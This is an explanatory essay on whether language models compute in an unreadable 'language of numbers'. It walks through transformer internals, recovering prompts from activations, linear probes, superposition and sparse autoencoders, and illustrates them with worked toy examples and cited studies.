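# Whether large language models compute in a language of numbers that humans cannot read

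## How a language model turns words into numbers and back

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes a sequence of words, computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and freely downloadable models such as Google's Gemma all work this way. Between the input text and the output text, the program handles only numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer these programs to learn what the numbers stand for.

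On May 7, 2026, Anthropic presented a tool for translating some of a language model's internal numbers into English. The company wrote in its announcement thread that models like Claude "talk in words but think in numbers", and that these numbers encode Claude's thoughts, though "not in a language we can read". The LessWrong post *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reproduces the thread. Quanta Magazine had already written in April 2025, in *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, that language models process information "in mathematical spaces, far from the world of words".

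Anthropic's wording contains three claims: the internal states are numbers, the numbers form a language, and humans cannot read it. The first is true, but it is true of all software. A phone stores a photograph as a list of numbers. Computers usually store the word "Hello" as 72, 101, 108, 108, 111, which anyone with the standard character table can read. Some numbers encode language and most don't, so the numerical form alone doesn't determine whether the states are a language or whether humans can read them.

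Anthropic's statements about whether humans can read the numbers vary in strength. The blog post of the same day, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says more mildly, "We can't easily decode them". The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), makes a narrower claim still, that the model's states are opaque to a human reader "as lists of raw numbers". The same would be true of a sound file, since nobody can hum a tune from its list of samples, even though a loudspeaker can play it. The thread assumes without argument that the numbers are a language, but Anthropic had suggested in March 2025 that Claude has a kind of universal "language of thought", because it processes a sentence in partly the same way whichever human language the sentence is in.

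### From a prompt to a probability

A sensible continuation of the prompt "The colour of the fourth planet is" is "red". A person gets to that answer by first identifying the planet as Mars, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The program first cuts the prompt into tokens. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Suppose each of the seven words in the prompt is one token. Each token has an ID, which selects one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. At this point the vector for "planet" is the same in every sentence that contains the word.

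Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process these vectors in a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer reads the vector at every token position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has one such vector, which is a few hundred numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The residual stream does no processing itself. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel, because what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

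Each layer does two things. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for both.

The attention step moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head multiplies the residual vector by each of three matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the position of "is", the head takes the dot product of the query there with the key at that position and at every earlier one. (A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way.) The head divides these products by the square root of the number of entries in a key and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to average the values from the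 same positions, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". Heads could bring information from "colour", "fourth" and "planet" to the last position in this way.

The second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers that come out of the nonlinear function are called neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation in which each neuron detects a pattern in the stream and, when that pattern is present, adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's value. If a model does get from "fourth planet" to Mars, an MLP is a plausible place for that to happen.

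After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the residual vector at the final position. The unembedding matrix holds one fixed vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its fixed vector with that residual vector.

This example uses invented numbers to show the whole path in a model with one layer, vectors of four numbers and three candidate tokens. The embedding of "is" is (0, 0, 1, 0). The attention step adds (1, −1, 0, 1) and the MLP adds (1, 0, 0, 0), so the final vector is (2, −1, 1, 1).

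| Candidate | Its vector in the unembedding matrix | Dot product with (2, −1, 1, 1) | Score *s* | eˢ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 | 4 | 54.6 | 84.4% |
| orange | (1, 0, 1, −1) | 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 11.4% |
| blue | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0 − 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.2% |

The last two columns show the softmax function, the same rescaling that attention uses. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, here 64.7. The program then samples, drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks "red" about 84 times in 100. This draw is the only random step. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run gives the same output every time if the random-number generator's state, the weights, the input and the numerical environment are all fixed. The program appends the drawn token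 to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

Since the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum. Of the 4 points for "red", the embedding contributes 1, attention 2 and the MLP 1. Ferrando and colleagues derive the same split for full-sized models, and researchers use it to find which component raised an answer's score. Unlike the toy model, real models rescale the vector before each step and before the unembedding. In a deep model, the split also counts only direct contributions, so it misses how an early layer's output changes what later layers compute.

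Words appear in this process only as the token IDs at the start and the token drawn at the end. No word is attached to any vector in between. The final vector still has a built-in relation to words, because the program next compares it with a list of vectors, one for each token. The program makes no such comparison for a vector halfway through the layers.

### What later tokens read

When the model processes a new token, its attention heads in every layer take information from the vectors at earlier positions, and those vectors contain far more than the identity of the token at each position. Quanta Magazine's description of the loop, in which the program adds the new token to the input and feeds it all back in, is correct but leaves this out, so it suggests that the model starts from only the written text at every new token.

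The software keeps the keys and values of all past tokens in memory, in the key-value cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes how this works. The software first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values. After that, each step processes only the newest token. In each layer, the software computes that token's query, key and value, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the cached keys.

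Engineers usually regard the cache as a way to save time. A position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so its vectors do not change when new tokens arrive, and a program without the cache could recompute them from the text. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) starts from the same property but describes the cache as the system's exact internal state, which carries the past into the next step. Both descriptions are right. The text and the model fully determine the stored vectors, but those vectors hold results that may not appear in the text. If a model worked out "Mars" at the token "planet", every later token can use that result even though the text never mentions Mars.

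Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the stored vectors, even where they disagree with the text, by intervention, which means changing an activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) did this with small family trees. They recorded a model's vectors for two short texts. The first states that Beth is Alice's daughter and then that Carol is Beth's. The second describes Daisy, Eve and Fiona in the same way. In the first set of vectors, they replaced those at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from the second set. They then froze the edited set and asked the model about Eve.

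Two explanations were possible. If the vectors at a name carry a tag such as "has mother Daisy", the model should now treat Daisy as Eve's mother. If the model stores the shape of the family separately and attaches names to places in it, Eve should move into Beth's place and become Alice's daughter. In 50 trials per condition, Gemma-3-27B answered as if Alice were Eve's mother. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter. Neither text supports the answer "Alice", because one never mentions Eve and the other makes her Daisy's child. Qin and colleagues found similar patterns in all 14 kinds of relation they tried and in every model that could do the task. They also planted what they call "false memories" by directly altering a small set of stored keys and values.

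There is also evidence from a much larger commercial model, though it is less consistent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the second line of a rhyming couplet, and changed the model's vector only at the line break before that line. The rhyme at the end of the line changed from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house" in only about half of the attempts.

The cache has one limitation that matters for "thinking in numbers". A head in layer 20 can read what the earlier positions contained after layer 19, but not what they contained after layer 40. So a result that appears only near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only through the token that the program drew. Quanta Magazine gives GPT-2's vocabulary as about 50,000 tokens, so each token carries less than 16 bits, while the vector behind it has 768 numbers even in the smallest GPT-2.

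This is probably one reason why models do better when they write out intermediate steps. The text a model produces on the way to its answer is called its chain of thought, and it makes models much more accurate, according to Quanta Magazine. It consists of ordinary tokens that anybody can read. When Anthropic says that models think in numbers, it means the processing in their activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) distinguishes this processing, in which a model can use a concept without writing it down, from the written scratchpad. Some experimental models bring the two closer together by skipping the token and passing the vector itself back to the bottom of the stack.

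### Weights, activations and single neurons

The word "numbers" can mean weights or activations, and Anthropic's claim is about activations. The weights are the entries of the embedding, query, key, value, MLP and unembedding matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the model uses the weights to compute while it runs on a particular text. In the toy example, the vector for "red", (1, 0, 1, 1), consists of weights, and (2, −1, 1, 1) is an activation. If the prompt asked for the third planet instead, the vector for "red" would stay the same but the activation would change.

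Press accounts sometimes confuse the fixed parts of a model with the numbers it computes for each prompt. The Free Press, in *AI Isn’t Human. Stop Talking About It Like It Is*, objected in July 2026 to talk of Claude's inner life and told readers that Claude merely "has code it can target and deploy" to answer a prompt, including "a chunk of numbers" for the concept of Mars. But the program's code and weights stay the same from one question to the next. "Chunk" is also misleading because it suggests a block of numbers set aside for Mars, and researchers seldom find a block devoted to a single concept.

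There is a mathematical reason not to expect individual numbers in the residual stream to have meanings of their own. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would produce exactly the same outputs even though every number in every residual vector would be different. The rotation would not change how the vectors lie relative to each other, which is all that their dot products depend on.

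Single neurons in the MLP are more likely to match single concepts. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, rules out free rotation and makes the model's features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons. (A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that the activations represent.) Even so, a neuron typically fires for several unrelated things, and a concept is typically spread over many neurons. The likely cause is that the model has too few numbers to give each feature its own. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers, so halfway through a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues calculate, the stream has to carry the results of 100 times as many neurons as it has numbers. Models seem to use superposition, which means storing more features than they have numbers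 and letting the features overlap. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) cites an experiment that split the activity of a 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 separate features. That count is only a rough guide, because it depends in part on how many features the researchers allow their method to look for, but it is far more than one feature per neuron.

So looking up neuron 301 in a dictionary of neurons won't tell anyone what it means. This is a good part of why activations are hard to read, and the difficulty comes more from looking for meaning in individual neurons than from a lack of meaning to find.

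### What it would mean to read them

"Read" is the least precise word in Anthropic's sentence. If someone were given the vectors that a model computed for "The colour of the fourth planet is", but not the text, at least three things could count as reading them.

One way to read activations is to recover the input from them, either the text itself or some property of it, for example that it is in English and about astronomy. Success proves that the information is present in the activations. It does not prove that anyone understands them, just as unzipping a file does not prove that one understands its contents. Nor does it prove that the model uses the information. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) makes this last point about linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to detect one chosen property in an activation. A probe may detect that a text is in Spanish even if the model does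 not use that information.

A more demanding kind of reading names the concepts that the activations represent, including those the text never mentions, such as Mars in this example. But the reader chooses the name, and it may be wrong. A pattern labelled "Mars" might represent planets in general, rusty things, or the start of a word beginning with "Mar", and these could all look alike on a single prompt. The label is more credible if the same pattern appears wherever Mars is relevant (in questions about moons, Roman gods or rovers) and not elsewhere.

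The most demanding kind explains the computation that produced "red", including which vectors led to which others and by what steps. It is hard to do this without interventions. If the model goes from "fourth planet" to Mars and from Mars to red, then replacing the pattern for Mars with the pattern for Neptune halfway through should change the answer to blue, even though the prompt is the same.

A changed answer is not enough to show what an activation represents. In the toy example, changing the second number of the final vector from −1 to 3 raises the score of "blue" from 1 to 5 and its probability from 4% to 71%. This shows that the number affects the output, which was already clear from the table, but not whether it represents anything about planets. Large enough changes to an activation will nearly always change the output in some way. The experiment by Qin and colleagues was informative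 because two explanations predicted different answers, Daisy and Alice, before anyone ran the model.

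## What can be recovered from the numbers: the input text and its properties

Given a model's weights and the activations it computed at every token of a prompt, a program can reconstruct the prompt word for word. Researchers did not always expect this, because many individual steps inside a transformer lose information. A function that turns negative numbers into zero, for example, gives the same result for −1 and −5. Companies that store text as vectors also commonly assume that nobody can recover the wording, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026).

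*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, unlike a row of the embedding matrix, which represents one token. A separate model computes text embeddings so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. The paper's method, Vec2Text, uses a trained model to guess the passage from its vector. It then computes the embedding of the guess, and a second model revises the guess using the difference between the two vectors. These last two steps repeat for up to 50 rounds.

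Vec2Text's first guess was never exactly right on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens. With 50 rounds of revision and a search over several candidates at each round, it recovered 92% of them exactly. For web passages embedded with an OpenAI model, it exactly recovered 60.9% of those with about 32 tokens and 8% of those with about 81. Inexact results still revealed a lot about the text. From embeddings of clinical notes, the method recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' full names.

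Elaasar and Lopes ran Vec2Text on passages of 60 to 80 characters, using a newer OpenAI embedding model, and recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones. They allowed only five rounds and no search over alternatives, so the lower rates don't show that newer embeddings are safer. They suspect that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" helped with the health questions. If so, part of the success comes from predictable wording rather than from the vector.

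### Why two prompts almost never share a vector

The activations inside a language model are a richer source than a text embedding because every layer has one vector per token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that even the last token's vector after the final layer almost always identifies the prompt. A function is injective if different inputs never give the same output. Squaring is not injective, for example, because 3 and −3 both give 9. The function in the paper takes a prompt as input and gives that last vector as output.

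The proof considers two different prompts and identifies the weights for which their last vectors would coincide. If the model consists of sufficiently smooth (real-analytic) functions, the squared distance between the vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has probability zero of landing in it, just as a dart has probability zero of hitting an infinitely thin line. One choice of weights that gives the prompts different last vectors is enough to rule out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for example by making an attention head at the last position attend almost only to the first token where the prompts differ. A model with random initial weights therefore almost surely gives the two prompts different last vectors. They then show that gradient descent, which adjusts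 the weights in small steps during training, cannot move a sizeable region of possible weights into the thin set.

The theorem applies only to transformers in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must take a finite number of steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could still deliberately build an exception by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

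The theorem also assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer has. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the proof does not cover low-precision training or the clipping of weights. Limited precision matters in principle because a vector of 768 16-bit numbers holds 12,288 bits, while distinguishing all possible 800-token texts with a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 12,490. Some of these texts must therefore share a last vector.

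Nobody sampling ordinary text has found two different prompts that produce the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors at the last token of 100,000 prompts, around 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model or layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended each token in the vocabulary to them in turn, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no match. Von Strauss found no matches in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few matches.

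### How SipIt rebuilds a prompt

An injective function has only one possible input for each output, but finding that input may still be hard. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, makes the search manageable by recovering the input one token at a time.

Suppose someone has the vectors from one layer for all seven tokens of "The colour of the fourth planet is". The first vector depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs the model on one candidate token after another until the result matches that vector, which identifies "The". It then keeps "The" fixed and tries candidates for the second position until it finds "colour", and so on to the last token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 350,000 trials, whereas the number of possible seven-token prompts has 33 digits. SipIt usually needs far fewer trials than that maximum, because it uses the size and direction of the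 mismatch to decide which candidates to try first. On compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

In a test on the smallest GPT-2, SipIt recovered all 100 prompts exactly. Each prompt had 20 tokens and took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when the program tried candidates in random order. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method does not rely on guessing plausible text, as Vec2Text may. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on another 100 prompts and also recovered every one. Their own variant, which finalizes a token only after a longer search, recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of ten-token prompts in its two main settings, depending on how many candidates it checked. Its errors were mostly on common function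 words.

To recover the input text, SipIt needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position. A company that runs its own model has both, so the activations do not hide the text from it. The text can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. They argue that anyone who stores activations should protect them like the text itself.

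SipIt only checks whether two vectors match and never interprets them. It would work just as well on a function that scrambled text meaninglessly, as long as each scrambled vector depended only on the tokens so far and no two candidate tokens gave the same vector. Because it returns only the prompt, it cannot show whether the model worked out "Mars".

### Reading one property with a linear probe

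A linear probe does attach a meaning to part of an activation, but a person has to choose the meaning in advance. To find out whether a model's activations contain the size of a number in the text, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Collect many texts with numbers in them and label each number with its true value.
2. Run the model on the texts and store the activation at the last token of each number, in one chosen layer.
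3. Fit a direction, meaning a list of coefficients as long as the activation, whose dot product with the activation predicts the label as closely as possible.
4. Test the prediction on examples that played no part in the fitting.

The fourth step matters because a probe could otherwise memorise which activation goes with which label. The prediction is

ŷ = **w** · **h** + b,

where **h** is the activation, **w** the fitted direction and b a single fitted number. Fitting means choosing **w** and b to minimise

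Σ (yᵢ − **w** · **h**ᵢ − b)² + λ‖**w**‖²,

where yᵢ is the true label of example i. The last term penalises large coefficients, which makes memorising harder. For a yes-or-no property, the probe converts the same sum into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + b)), and answers yes if the sum is above zero.

In an invented example, the activation is (2, −1, 1, 1) and the probe has **w** = (3, −1, 1, 1) and b = 0.2. The probe's output is 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 9.2. If the probe was trained to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number in the text, its estimate of that number is 2^9.2, or about 588, which is 1.4% too high if the number in the text is 580.

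### Numbers that probes rank better than the models do

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used probes of this kind on seven open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models could compare two numbers in the same notation perfectly, but they often failed at questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Yuchi and colleagues wanted to know whether the models failed to represent the numbers' sizes or represented them but still answered incorrectly.

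In Mistral-7B, a single linear probe recovered the logarithm of numbers written as ordinary decimals or in scientific notation. Its median error was about 2.3% of the number's value on test questions of the same form as the training questions, but 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. A probe fitted to only one notation did much worse on the other. The 2.3% error therefore depends on the narrow question format, and it does not show that Mistral has one number scale that works in any text.

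When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing these estimates identified the larger number no better than chance. Yuchi and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the activation at the end of the question to predict directly which number was larger. This probe was right on over 90% of test questions for every model, while the models' own answers were right on 50% to 70%.

| Model | Accuracy of the model's answer | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of the answer after fine-tuning |
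|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while each model was given one worked example. Some of the models seem not to have been doing the intended task. Llama-2 always chose the position that held the right answer in the example, and it switched positions when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the example's two numbers. All the models did better with more examples. Fine-tuning the models (training them further) on the same 8,000 questions raised the average accuracy of their answers from 57% to 92%.

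Yuchi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models both to give the right answer and to make the probe's task easier. That brought the average to 95%, although Llama-3.1 got slightly worse. This suggests that clearer internal comparisons help a model answer correctly. But the extra training changed the whole model, so the gain doesn't show how the original models arrived at their answers.

There are at least two explanations for the original gap. The models may have computed which number was larger but failed to use the result in their answers. Or their activations may have contained only the information needed to compare the numbers, and the probe learned to make the comparison from its 8,000 examples. The phrase "know more than they can say" fits the first explanation much better than the second.

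### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Injectivity makes it harder to interpret probes. If the activations determine the prompt, they contain every property of the prompt, including whether it has an even number of letters. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that a powerful enough probe, given enough data, can learn any task from an encoding that loses nothing. Such a probe computes the property itself. We therefore learn little from the presence of a property, and more from how easily a simple method can extract it.

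The main argument for keeping probes linear is that the model could extract the same information with a similar operation. A linear probe can only multiply the numbers by weights and add the results. An attention head also starts by multiplying the residual vector by matrices, so Yuchi and colleagues point out that if one direction gives the size of a number in the text, the next layer could extract it too.

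Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label words by part of speech, using vectors from ELMo, an older language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on random labels, with each word in the vocabulary keeping the same label wherever it appeared. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the network could memorise almost any labelling, its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

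*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these random tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. A better control checks for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would work when patched into the model. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments still beat their controls.

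When a linear probe fails to recover information, the information may still be there in another form. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) could not reconstruct exact numbers with linear probes. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used nonlinear probes and recovered exact integers almost every time from the embeddings of number tokens, which follow wave-like patterns rather than a straight line. The same probes scored zero on two controls, random vectors and shuffled embeddings, which supports the conclusion that the information came from the embeddings.

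None of these controls shows that the model uses the property, because that requires an intervention. For the comparison of 5.7 × 10² and 580, a researcher could subtract a multiple of **w** from the activation, enough to reverse the probe's output, and let the remaining layers run. If this switched the model's answer more often than an equally large change in a random direction did, the model would probably be using what the probe reads. If the answer stayed the same, the model might be getting the comparison from somewhere else in the activations, or not comparing the numbers at all. Yuchi and colleagues did not try this, and they list it among the limits of their work.

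## How concepts are stored as directions and separated into features

A probe can find only a property that a researcher has already thought of. To read an activation without knowing in advance what is in it, researchers need a general idea of how models store concepts in lists of numbers. Most interpretability researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across all the numbers of an activation, and that the activation contains more of this pattern when the concept is more strongly present.

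The idea became popular through word vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to a 2013 paper by Mikolov and colleagues on an earlier type of language model. Its word vectors obeyed a kind of arithmetic:

emb(king) − emb(man) + emb(woman) ≈ emb(queen)

If concepts are stored as directions, the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", and we can call that vector the gender direction. This arithmetic works better on some examples than on others. With GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, it gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in one test but less than 30% in a larger one.

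### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, extended the idea from word vectors to activations in general. They call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction **d**ᵢ and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength xᵢ of its feature:

**h** = x₁**d**₁ + x₂**d**₂ + … + xₙ**d**ₙ

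A model may need many nonlinear steps to detect that a sentence is sarcastic. According to the linear representation hypothesis, it then records the result by adding a certain amount of one particular vector. Only this recording step has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues find the hypothesis plausible because most of a neural network's computation is multiplying vectors by matrices, which makes it easy for one layer to write a direction and another to read it.

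The hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version all features are directions, and a single good counterexample would refute it. In the weak version some features are directions, and Lee and colleagues complain that this can hardly fail, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They propose that anyone making the claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the texts. The feature y then counts as linearly represented if some matrix **W** and vector **b** keep the average prediction error ℓ within a tolerance ε chosen in advance:

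E[ℓ(**W** **h** + **b**, y)] ≤ ε

This is a linear probe with a minimum passing score. Lee and colleagues would use an intervention to test the separate claim that the model uses the feature.

A model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello shows why the details of the linear representation hypothesis matter. Linear probes that tried to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. But the same kind of probe was 99% accurate when researchers asked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model did store the board linearly, but it classified pieces by whose turn it was rather than by color. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. Even so, many researchers take it for granted. Lee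 and colleagues counted 447 papers from 2025 that used the phrase, up from 11 in 2023, and a large share of the papers they classified rely on the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

### Three features in two dimensions

At first sight, a vector of 768 numbers can hold only 768 features, because a space with 768 dimensions has room for only that many directions at right angles to each other. Right angles are convenient because they keep the features from disturbing each other. If all directions have length 1, reading feature j with a dot product gives

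**d**ⱼ · **h** = xⱼ + Σ xᵢ (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ), summed over all other features i.

The first term is the true strength of the feature. The sum is interference from the other features, and it is zero if the directions are perpendicular. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so some interference is unavoidable.

A simple example has three features, "astronomy", "baseball" and "French", in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. Each active feature has strength 1.

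| Active features | Activation | Readings for astronomy, baseball, French | Readings with negative numbers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Astronomy | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Astronomy and baseball | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative, so a nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero removes all of it. When two are active, the reading for each is half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel out, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of these features.

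The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once. If each of the three is active in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 1% of the texts with any active feature have more than one. If each is active in half of all texts, that share rises to 57%. Most concepts are rare. For example, very few sentences are about Mars, and fewer still are about both Mars and baseball.

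Real activations have many more dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, instead of 0.5. It still matters that features are rarely active, because with 100 others active at strength 1, random interference typically adds up to about 0.36.

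Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn superposition on their own. They trained networks to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then rebuild all five. When all the features were usually active, a network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were mostly inactive, it stored more than two in overlapping directions. Networks without a nonlinear function at the output never did this. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real models, whose true features nobody knows.

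### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of this kind, researchers can try to recover both the directions and their strengths from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that attempts this. Researchers train it on millions of activations from a model whose weights they leave unchanged.

Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every entry in a large dictionary:

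fᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ · **h** + bᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, adds up the dictionary's directions in those strengths to rebuild the activation:

**ĥ** = **c** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

Training adjusts all the **e**ᵢ, bᵢ, **d**ᵢ and **c** to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

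The three-feature example shows why the penalty is necessary. Astronomy and baseball at strength 1 give the activation (0.5, 0.87), but so do astronomy and baseball at strength 2 together with French at strength 1. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so their error is the same, but the correct one has a smaller penalty because its strengths add up to 2 instead of 5.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strong a feature is. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE outputs 0.9. Newer designs avoid this, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number K of the strongest entries, but then someone has to choose K. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment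 on artificial data made from 128 known features. An SAE of this type recovered 98.4% of the features with K = 20 and 23.4% with K = 50. With a real language model, researchers have no list of true features that would reveal such a failure.

The training loss does not measure whether the directions are meaningful. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training would be just as successful if no human could make sense of any of them. Many do make sense, but people have to establish this empirically after training, one feature at a time.

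### Thirty-four million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known attempt is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024). Anthropic had already used SAEs on a one-layer model, but it was an open question whether they would work on a commercial one. The researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at each token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, where 0% is no better than always giving the average activation and 100% is perfect. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million in use.

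To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. For one feature in the largest dictionary, nearly all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was also active on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. They had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations matched the label. Strong activations matched it well, while weaker ones also occurred on other bridges and tourist attractions.

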